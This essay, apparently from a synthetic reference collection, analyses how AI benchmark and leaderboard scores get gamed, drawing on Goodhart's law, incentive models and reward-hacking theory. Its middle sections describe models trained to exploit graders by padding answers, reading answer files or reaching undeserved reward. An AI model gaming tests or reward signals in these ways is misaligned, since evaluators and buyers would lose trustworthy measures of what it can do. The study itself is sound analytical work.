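# Gaming of AI evaluation metrics and the return to expert judgement

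## The argument that public metrics give way to experts

Evaluating an artificial intelligence system means finding out what it can do, how well it does it and what harm it might cause. Most people outside the field see the results as a number, such as a percentage on a test or a place in a ranking. The companies that build the systems watch the same numbers and work to improve them. This has led to the argument that no such number can stay informative for long, and that evaluation will have to return to the judgement of specialists.

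The Intelligence Index shows how a public metric can affect costly purchasing decisions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), uses the index to give each model a single score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the score as a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter. Artificial Analysis (2025) says that "leading corporations, media, research and government institutions" are among those who trust its platform. In *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, published in the French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique, Souissi (2026) used the index to define an "efficiency zone" for IT directors: at least 50 points at under $2 per task. By the figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) released on October 27, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol falls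 inside the zone, with 55 points at $1.27 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 falls outside it, with 58 points at $10.04. Souissi also calculated that 20,000 tasks a month would cost $200,800 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $19,200 with GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model.

An IT director presumably wants to know whether a model will do her company's work, on its own documents and code, well enough to justify the cost. The index doesn't measure that directly. Artificial Analysis concedes that it "may not apply directly to every use case", but maintains that no other metric sums up the models more usefully. Souissi printed a second ranking beside it, from Arena, a website where people compare models' answers blind and vote for the better one. The two rankings put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder in opposite orders, so at most one can be right for any one buyer. Astra was third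 on the index and 36th on Arena, while Muse Wonder was eighth on the index and third on Arena.

Officials also use such scores, for other purposes. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses test scores as one of two measures of AI performance, alongside the price of running a model. The White House's economists wanted an early sign of AI's effect on the economy, because productivity statistics arrive too late to give one.

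### Terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, is a benchmark of 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or, as on Arena, by users' votes. Both yield *public metrics*, which are scores that people without technical training can use to compare systems.

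The *target quality* is what a reader wants to learn about from a score. FrontierCode has an unusually clear one, which is whether the project's maintainer would accept the change the AI wrote. Asking a maintainer after every run would be slow and expensive, so the benchmark uses a *proxy*, an easier-to-measure substitute for the target quality. The proxy consists of automated tests and a rubric, or list of criteria, that a language model applies. The maintainer's own decision would be *expert judgement*, a specialist's assessment that no fixed scoring rule fully determines.

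*Gaming* means raising a score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose a developer trains a model to write code that the grading model scores highly, but human maintainers still reject its changes as often as before. That would be gaming, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive.

A score can also mislead when nobody has gamed it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a tester can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which a tester cannot. On this view, validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence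 that it is intelligent. Similarly, in January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers reported that scores on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, had risen from 4 to 72 percent in one year, but added that AI agents could not yet fully replace a remote executive assistant. Both statements can be true without any cheating, since fixing software bugs and managing someone's diary are different jobs.

A test may be a poor proxy from the day it is released, so a gap between its scores and the quality it is meant to measure is not enough to establish gaming.

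### Porter on why outsiders want numbers

*Trust in Numbers* (1995; new edition 2020), by the historian Theodore Porter, gives the best-known explanation of why anyone would prefer a score to a maintainer's decision, even if the decision is what readers care about. Porter argues that business and government took up numbers because of political pressure, and not, as the usual story has it, because they copied the success of physics and chemistry. Members of a profession that outsiders trust decide by personal judgement, with figures as one input, but outsiders who distrust a profession demand explicit rules that anyone can check and that leave little room for discretion. Porter calls this "mechanical objectivity". On his account, the move to numbers is a sign of a profession's weakness and need not produce better decisions.

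One of his cases concerns Victorian life insurance. Some British companies took premiums for years and then failed, leaving customers with nothing to claim. A parliamentary committee asked actuaries, the mathematicians who price insurance, how the government could tell a sound company from an unsound one. According to the blog Surfing Complexity, which quotes the book, experienced actuaries from reputable firms replied that no objective procedure could. They said a sound company "depends on judgment and discretion", and that rules the state imposed on everyone might only produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell, who had testified to another committee a decade earlier, feared that the post of government actuary would go to some brilliant mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the trade.

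The actuaries won. Jerome Ravetz, who reviewed the book in 1997 ("In Numbers We Trust", *Issues in Science and Technology*), adds that they also argued that too much openness would alarm the public, and proposed regulating through private, informal understandings. So the people who said that only experts could judge an insurer were insurance men themselves, and they were asking for the judging to be done in private.

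American army engineers had less luck. Early in the twentieth century, others mostly accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures for the value of dams and waterways on the Corps's authority. About 1940, as Porter recounts in *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, railroads and utility companies began to fight those figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, produced its own analyses, which favoured irrigation where the Corps favoured flood control. These disputes led to increasingly standardised routines for counting costs and benefits. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality*, describes the result as public rationality in a "highly impersonal form". It was never as impersonal as it looked, because although a project had to show benefits greater than its costs, people kept bargaining over what counted as a benefit.

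The actuaries kept their discretion and the engineers lost theirs because the engineers faced stronger challenges from outsiders. The accuracy of the two professions' judgements had little to do with it. AI scores fit this pattern reasonably well, since a buyer who cannot inspect a model and does not trust the company selling it has good reason to want a score from someone else.

Porter's history is also a reason to doubt that evaluation will return to experts. If people adopted numbers because they did not trust specialists, the failure of the numbers will not by itself give them reason to trust specialists. They may instead ask for new numbers, or ask experts to justify themselves in terms that laypeople can check. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that this second demand can distort the experts' reasoning.

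### The five premises

The argument for a return to experts runs as follows.

1. A public metric must be fixed in advance, simple, and comparable across systems.
2. Developers gain from high scores, and they can see or infer what earns them.
3. Under that pressure, scores rise without a matching rise in the target quality.
4. Repairs to the metric fail in their turn, or need specialists to carry them out and interpret the results.
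5. Expert judgement withstands the same pressure better than public metrics do.

Therefore evaluation comes to rest on experts.

Premise 1 follows from what a public metric is for. A layperson can use a score only if it is short and means the same thing for every model. Artificial Analysis tests all models under identical conditions for this reason. It also held back changes to its index in 2026 to keep the scale stable through several major model launches. A fixed metric can still be revised, however, and the company launched version 4 of the index in January, version 4.2 in September and version 5 in October. Frequent revision gives developers less time to adapt to any one set of tests, but it makes scores harder for readers to compare over time. The company put the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download and run it) at 3 points on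 version 4.3 and 12 points on version 5. The 12-point gap is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose files had not yet been released; the best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. A reader who saw only the change from 3 to 12 might think that open-weight models had suddenly fallen behind, but a good part of the change may come from the choice of tests.

Small margins between the top models strengthen the incentive in premise 2. In Souissi's table, one point separated Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, from Claude Opus 5.5. FrontierCode carries 15 percent of the weight in the index, so full credit on nine more of its 132 tasks would raise a model's total by about one point, enough to close that gap. Large sums depend on such rankings. Stanford HAI warns that claims based on benchmark results increasingly influence investment and regulation. Arena itself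 has become a substantial business, with annualised revenue of $100 million from its paid evaluation service, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

It is less clear whether developers can see what earns the points. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60 percent of the Intelligence Index, so a developer cannot look up the answers to most of it. But Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, the number of tasks, the prompts and, for some tests, the names of the language models that do the grading. A developer can infer a good deal from these about what kind of work will score well, which is why premise 2 includes inferring as well as seeing.

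Premise 3 is a version of Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is harder to establish than its popularity suggests. Rising scores do not prove it, because the models may have improved. To show that a score has risen more than the target quality, a critic needs a separate measure of that quality, and if an easy and reliable one existed, nobody would have needed the proxy. The word "matching" also makes the premise a matter of degree. A developer who gains ten points, six of them from real improvement, has gamed the metric a little and left it partly informative.

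Premise 4 combines two claims, one of which is that repairs to metrics fail. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of the company's metric, which gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the top models' scores had become too high to distinguish them. If the private questions stay private and keep tracking useful work, the claim that repairs fail is false for this metric.

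The other half of the argument is that a successful repair brings specialists back in. In a loose sense this is trivially true, because specialists have always written the benchmarks. For version 5, physicists revised the questions in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, and Artificial Analysis cut the set from 70 questions to 40 by removing those that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. But a layperson can still read the resulting score, so the argument is interesting only if specialists are also needed to tell people what the score means.

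There are also signs that reading a public score properly takes expertise. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much per task. A buyer who chooses the model for its 58 points and then runs it at the lowest setting won't get the performance that score measures, and the headline number doesn't show this. Composite scores can also hide a model's strength at particular tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 12 points overall but came first in October on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, so the total would have misled a buyer who needed a model for that work. Both facts are public, though, and a patient amateur could find them. The expertise needed to read a score properly probably varies from metric to metric.

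The argument depends most on premise 5, which people usually defend least. The premise is comparative, so experts may be slow, biased and expensive and still satisfy it, as long as their verdicts decay less than scores do when developers have money at stake. The example of the Victorian actuaries can support either side. They may well have been right that a fixed formula would miss things an experienced eye would catch, but they also had an interest in the outcome. Without premise 5, the other four show only that public metrics fail, and people who gave up on a failed metric could turn to something other than experts, such as their own trial or a friend's advice.

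### A strong and a weak reading

People who make this argument often say "inevitably" without specifying how strong a claim they mean. On the strong reading, every public metric that developers have reason to pursue will stop tracking its target quality, and no repair that keeps it readable to laypeople will fix it. To refute this, a critic would need only one metric that laypeople can read, that developers have pursued hard for a long time, and that still tracks its target quality.

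On the weak reading, public metrics usually lose much of their meaning when the stakes are high, and expert judgement usually holds up better. A single durable metric would not refute this, but evidence that durable metrics are common, or that experts become unreliable about as often as scores do, would. The weak reading is therefore easier to defend, but it justifies a smaller change in practice. Someone who accepts the strong reading should stop consulting leaderboards altogether, whereas the weak reading lets them keep using leaderboards, with less trust the higher the stakes and the older the test, and pay for an expert opinion where a mistake would be serious.

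On the strong reading, every public metric must fail, including a rubric that experts write and publish as a score, so only judgement that is never published as a number is safe. The weak reading allows mixtures, in which experts write the tasks, a fixed rule scores the answers and somebody replaces the tasks every few months.

### Using a score one distrusts

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, offer some evidence that readers do not ignore a metric once they learn that developers game it, so the problem may not correct itself. They interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, for 30 to 45 minutes each about how they choose language models. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies such models. The others worked on human–computer interaction, on systems and privacy, or in an interdisciplinary area.

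Seven of the eight researchers recognised that companies can tune their models to fixed benchmarks. Five raised the possibility that people manipulate the votes on sites like Arena, though all eight still preferred voting sites to fixed tests. The researchers still used the rankings as a rough first filter, which one described as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". There are too many models to try them all, so even a poor shortlist is useful.

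Sadeghi and colleagues write that all eight participants showed this pattern of distrust and continued use, but their own tallies support a weaker claim. They coded six of the eight as pragmatic sceptics and only three as using leaderboards to filter candidates, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. One said of model rankings, "I've never checked it", which does not fit continued use. The pattern looks real for a few of the participants, but a sample of eight recruited through one university department and personal contacts cannot show how common it is elsewhere.

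The most telling form of dependence on leaderboards in the interviews came from peer review. All three language-processing researchers said that reviewers of their papers expect comparisons with the top-ranked models. A researcher who thinks the leaderboard worthless still needs it, because other people will judge her work by it. This is close to Porter's mechanism, because a reviewer who cannot rerun the experiments asks for a comparison he can check. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such demand.

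When the participants could choose freely, seven of the eight said they relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one attributed 90 percent of their usage to them. In his review of Porter, Ravetz describes something similar among high-energy physicists, who rely more on close knowledge of one another's reliability than on formal checks. People with well-informed colleagues, at least, are therefore already retreating from the public metric to informed judgement, but most buyers have no such colleagues. Even the researchers could struggle with the raw scores. One from outside language processing admitted, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%", referring to a widely used multiple-choice test. A colleague's recommendation may also start from a leaderboard, in which case the score still influences the choice indirectly.

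For premise 2, this means that readers' distrust of a metric does little to reduce developers' incentive to optimize for it. A model that misses the shortlist never gets the hands-on trial that might have shown its strengths, so its developer has reason to pursue a high ranking even when readers no longer trust the ranking.

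## Whether optimising a measure must spoil it

People who defend premise 3, that scores rise faster than quality once developers optimise for them, usually cite Goodhart's law without further argument. The law started as a joke about monetary policy. Several versions now circulate, some much stronger than others.

### Three statements of the law

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each bank tended to pick the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these measures had stopped tracking income steadily, and the ones the banks had chosen were the worst affected. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for the sake of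 control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account on a central-banking blog, he calls this "a humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation".

Goodhart's explanation is that people change their behaviour to meet a target. He adds that the authorities also want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice. Part of the pattern may be due to chance. A bank that picks the steadiest of several measures has probably picked one whose past steadiness was partly luck, so it would have become less steady even if nobody had reacted to the target.

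*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a similar law from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, which arguably predates Goodhart's. According to Campbell, the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a school experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors' pay depended on how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

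The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Strathern.

Goodhart wrote "tend to", and Campbell made the damage a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence has neither qualification, so it is the natural slogan for the strong reading of the argument, that every public metric must fail. Campbell's version is closer to the weak reading. Unlike the others, he also thought that chasing an indicator could damage the activity itself as well as its measurement. An inflated score is a much smaller problem when the model is still improving than when it is getting worse.

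### Four mechanisms

None of these statements specifies how the damage happens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a score equals quality plus random noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose quality and noise are both normally distributed, and the noise has half the standard deviation of the quality. A model that scores ten points above the mean will then, on average, be only eight points above the mean in quality. A developer who tests many private variants and publishes the best one deliberately uses this effect to get a higher score.

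Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided", but its harm is limited. The top scorer is still the best choice, and a reader who knows how noisy the test is can adjust the score downward. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", the standard rule for adjusting an estimate using prior knowledge.

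*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, is a likely example. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts that OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. A weak model that gains ten points on such a benchmark has probably become better at fixing bugs. But for a model near the top, many of the remaining points depend on faulty tests, and to get them it may have to guess what the test's author had in mind or remember the published answer. This problem is harder to correct for than noise because it can't be detected in the middle of the range.

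*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automatic grader may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A developer who trains a model against that grader gets longer answers that are no better. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that language models favour longer answers when they act as judges.

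*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The evaluator chooses a metric, and the developer, knowing which one, optimises for it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had their own purposes from agents who act because of the evaluator's reward. They name the second case after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. A developer who trains on near-copies of a benchmark's questions because investors watch the score is an example of the second case.

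*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an early version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections have some merit. A developer can use any of the other mechanisms, for example by publishing a lucky variant or padding answers, so the adversarial category describes who acts and not how the score goes wrong. But premise 3 is about developers under pressure, and predicting what they will do requires modelling what they want and what they would give up to get it.

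### When test work competes with real work

The standard economic model for this is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Pay that depends on the measured tasks draws effort towards them and may draw it away from the rest. The paper's best-known example is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores.

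A simple version of the model applies to AI developers. Let *a* be a developer's effort on general quality and *b* its effort on work that helps only on the test, such as tuning the format of answers to suit a particular grader. The AI system's true value is *V* = *a*. Its score is *S* = *a* + *kb*, where each unit of test-specific effort earns *k* points. Each point brings the developer a reward *w* through sales, investment or reputation.

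Suppose first that the two kinds of work have a total cost of (a² + b²)/2, so that each gets harder the more of it the developer does, but neither makes the other harder. The developer chooses a and b to maximise w(a + kb) − (a² + b²)/2, which gives a = w and b = kw. The score is then w(1 + k²) while the true value is w, so the score overstates quality by a factor of 1 + k². Yet quality still rises in proportion to the reward, so doubling w doubles both the model's quality and its score.

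Now suppose that both kinds of work draw on the same engineers and computers, so that the cost is (a + b)²/2. The developer then puts all its effort into whichever kind earns more points per unit, which is general quality if k is below 1 and test-specific work if k is above 1. In the second case, V = 0. The table gives the results for a reward of 10 per point.

| Cost of effort | k | General effort (a) | Test effort (b) | Score (S) | True value (V) |
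|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Separate | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Shared | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shared | 2 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

The highest score in the table, 50, belongs to a model of ordinary quality, and the next highest, 40, to a worthless one. These cases differ in whether the two efforts compete, but nobody could tell them apart by their scores.

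Most developers presumably fall somewhere between the extremes. Suppose the cost is (a² + b²)/2 + cab, where c runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (shared). With k = 2 and a reward of 10, true value is 10 when c = 0, about 5.3 when c = 0.25, and zero when c = 0.5. A large company that can hire a benchmark team without taking anyone off its main research is near the separate end. A small laboratory that can do only one big training run is probably nearer the shared end.

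The model leaves out that customers also notice quality. Suppose they pay the developer 10 for each unit of true value, whatever the score, and keep the shared cost and k = 2. With no reward for points, the developer sets a = 10. At a reward of 9 per point, general work earns 19 per unit and test work 18, so all effort still goes to quality, which nearly doubles to 19. At a reward of 11, general work earns 21 and test work 22, so the developer switches entirely to test work. The score jumps from 19 to 44, and the true value drops to zero. The change is this abrupt because the model assumes that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes. Without that assumption, quality would still rise and then fall as the reward grew, but more gradually.

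The model supports a mild form of premise 3 almost without conditions. As long as k is above zero and the two efforts have separate costs, the developer will do some test-specific work, because the first bit costs almost nothing and earns something. The harsh form, in which quality falls, requires that the two efforts compete and that the reward for points is high enough.

Whether rankings stay correct depends on how the developers differ. With separate costs, developers who differ only in how much they gain from each point are ranked correctly, since inflation multiplies all their scores by the same factor. (The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a related argument in defence of benchmarks, that rankings can remain reliable when scores do not.) If one developer is better at test-specific work, the order can reverse. For example, a developer with k = 1 and a reward of 10 scores 20 for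 a true value of 10, while a rival with k = 2 and a reward of 8 scores 40 for a true value of 8.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy was to weaken the incentive, in some cases to a fixed wage. That works for an employer, who sets the pay. In AI, no single party sets the reward for a point on a leaderboard, because it depends on how thousands of buyers, investors and reviewers use the ranking. An evaluator can more easily lower k, for instance by keeping questions private so that test-specific work brings less reward. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts that tests for auditing may need to be non-public for this reason, and notes that the public then sees less of how they work.

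### Proxies that no one can hack

The multitask model assumes that test-specific work exists. Evaluators might hope to design a score for which there is no such work, so that anything that raises the score also raises quality, or at least never lowers it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is possible.

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *policy* is a complete rule for how the system behaves. There is a true reward, which people care about, and a proxy reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Otherwise it is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

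Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. It is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second job is worth twice as much. A proxy can therefore safely leave something out, but in this example it can omit only one room.

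The main theorem applies when the available policies include an open set, meaning roughly that one can adjust behaviour a little in every direction. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value, which makes it useless. Considering only good policies doesn't help, since the policies within a small distance of the best also contain an open set.

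The reason is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Its total reward is the sum of those frequencies, each weighted by its reward, so each reward function has a direction in which the total rises fastest. If the directions for the true reward and the proxy differ even slightly, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other.

For a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that does not simply copy the true ranking but still distinguishes some policies from others. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward that reverses some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, the two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the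 policies' frequencies must not all lie on a single line. A line allows only two orders, forwards and backwards, so two reward functions that rank the policies differently must conflict unless one of them rates all the policies equally.

The safe proxy in this construction never reverses the true order, but it may leave some policies tied, as a coarse grade does. A pass mark that groups several models together could be safe where a ranking to the decimal point is not. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and an evaluator would already need to know the true ranking to recognise it.

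AI evaluation can fall under the finite case or the open one, depending on who is choosing. A buyer choosing among forty released models has a finite set. A developer deciding how to train the next model can adjust its behaviour in countless small ways, which is very nearly the open case. A computer can store only finitely many different models, but they are so numerous and so close together that the guarantee for the finite case has little practical use. Since premise 3 concerns what developers do, the theorem about the open case is the relevant one.

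This result still does not come close to showing that developers will game every score. A proxy is hackable if at least one change of policy would raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts even policies that score badly on the proxy but have a very high true reward. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it shouldn't matter that a dishwashing score would miss it. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies and found that optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some systems the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, much as quality does in the multitask model when the price of a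 point passes a threshold.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to cases where the reward is correct but the simulated world behaves differently from the real one. The paper is about training in simulation, but AI agents are often tested in a simulated workplace or computer system, which can be wrong in the same way. The negative result still holds for large sets of policies, so some pair of policies will be ranked in the wrong order, but the positive result does not. Even with a finite set of policies, there may be no imperfect simulation that is both informative and safe, because a policy's value depends on how the world works in a more complicated way than it depends on the rewards.

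### How large the errors can get

A proxy that sometimes misleads is hackable, whether it misleads slightly or completely. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how large the errors are, and especially how often very large ones occur.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write a score as S = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error independent of quality. They ask whether score and quality still correlate among the top scorers. The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Huge errors almost never occur under a normal distribution, but they are uncommon but far from negligible under a power law, which describes city sizes and personal wealth.

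When quality and error are both normally distributed, the link between score and quality weakens extremely slowly among the top scorers, and average quality keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. When quality has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, average quality rises at first, then falls sharply, and eventually returns to what random selection would give. Along the way, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers can drop to about −0.5.

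When errors in a score follow a power law, an error that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. A poor system needs a larger error than a good one to reach the top group, so it tends to overshoot by more. Among the systems in the top group, the worst therefore tend to have the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If score and quality have an overall correlation of 0.9 and the error has a thick tail, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent. To select safely within the top 1 percent, as a buyer does when she takes the top model from a list of a hundred, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. Their corresponding formula for normal errors allows much narrower selection.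 At a correlation of 0.9, score and quality still go together down to about the top 12 percent, and at 0.99 down to about the top two in a hundred billion.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached similar results for chatbot training. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will like, and add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot. The penalty is meant to limit the harm from errors in the reward model, but Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail if the errors have a heavy tail. The chatbot can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while being no more useful than at the start, by behaving almost exactly as before and, on rare occasions, producing an answer with an enormous undeserved reward. They call this outcome "catastrophic", though it means that training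 achieved nothing, not that it did harm. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, usefulness can rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used the models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and the distributions of scores mostly looked normal, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with undeserved high rewards and found some, but the gain was tiny compared with the penalty for producing them. This is mildly reassuring about automatic graders. However, both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and a developer has far more time to look for weaknesses than the eight hours on one chip that this search took.

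Both sets of results assume that error is independent of quality, which is doubtful for AI benchmarks. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and found that when quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, selecting on the score still raises quality without limit, however the two are related. They call this "benign" Goodhart because quality keeps rising even though the score stops distinguishing among the very best. When error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest, pushing the score up drives quality towards its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which quality falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality.

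A benchmark could plausibly have that bad kind of dependence. A developer with a weak model has more to gain from gaming the benchmark than one with a strong model, and less from competing honestly, so the largest measurement errors may well cluster among the weakest models. This is a guess based on incentives, and nobody seems to have tested it.

Benchmarks probably contain both light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. On a test of a few hundred items, the error from the chance selection of questions is close to normally distributed, and so is fairly harmless. A flaw that lets a model read the answer file is more serious, because it can move a model from the bottom of the table to the top in one step. Kwa and colleagues note that a limit on the reward prevents their catastrophic case, and a percentage score does have a limit. But the limit helps only if honest work can also reach it. If the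 best honest model scores 80 and a model using a trick scores 100, a reader who picks the top scorer will pick the model that used the trick.

All these results also describe selection from a given pool of candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi say they did not consider malicious or adversarial players, but developers under commercial pressure are at least sometimes adversarial. A developer who searches for flaws in a benchmark adds candidates with large errors to the pool, so errors that looked well behaved in the benchmark's first year may not stay that way.

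### When gaming is certain, likely or harmless

Some score inflation is close to certain for any public metric with real stakes. Picking the top score always favours luck to some extent, and developers benefit from test-specific work as long as it raises the score and does not crowd out anything more valuable. Premise 3 as stated is therefore widely true, but it is weaker than it sounds, because scores can overstate quality by half and still rank the models correctly.

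Serious damage becomes likely when work on the tests takes staff and computing power away from general improvement, when a point on the leaderboard is worth more to the developer than a satisfied customer, or when exploiting a single flaw can raise the score more than honest progress could. A measure can become a target without any of these conditions holding, and they vary between benchmarks. Where they are absent, a reader loses little by using the score, especially to rule out the bottom half rather than to pick a winner. This theory therefore does not prove the strong reading of the argument. Manheim, who helped to catalogue the ways in which metrics fail, thinks that even bad evaluations carry some information and that ignoring them is as much a mistake as trusting them.

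The theory counts equally against premise 5, because the proofs don't depend on who wrote the proxy. A rubric written and published by a panel of doctors is a fixed scoring rule, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to it just as it does to a multiple-choice test. A single expert whose tastes are stable enough to learn is also a fixed proxy, even if she has never written her criteria down. Expertise may lower k, since a specialist is harder to impress with padding, and it may make large errors rarer. Those would be real advantages, but they are differences of degree, and evaluators would have to measure them.

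Experts can also escape the theorems by changing what they look for. A specialist who notices a new trick can immediately start checking for it and mark down every model that uses it, whereas those models keep gaining points on a published benchmark until someone issues a new version. How much this helps depends on how quickly developers find new tricks and how quickly anyone notices them.

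## How developers gain rank on public leaderboards

Outsiders have studied gaming most closely on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Developers had good reason to want a high rank because, as the programmer Willison pointed out in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), by April 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

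### From votes to a rating

On Arena, a visitor types a request and two unnamed models answer it. She votes for the better answer and then sees both models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter has not yet seen the names.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players who have not all played one another. The method gives each AI model a strength, π, and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Arena uses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A wins two-thirds of its votes against B, and B wins two-thirds against C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, and they imply that A would win four-fifths of its votes against C, even if the two were never compared. Ranking models by their share of wins would be less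 fair, because a model could do well just by facing weak opponents.

Arena publishes models' strengths on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 16-point lead means winning about 52 percent of votes against the lower-rated model, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent.

Arena's leaderboard has been gamed despite being about as public as a metric can be, which suggests that openness does not protect a score from gaming. Anyone can vote and anyone can read the results, and Arena says the best evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion". Voters write their own questions, so there is no answer key or fixed list of questions to leak into a model's training data.

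### Private testing before release

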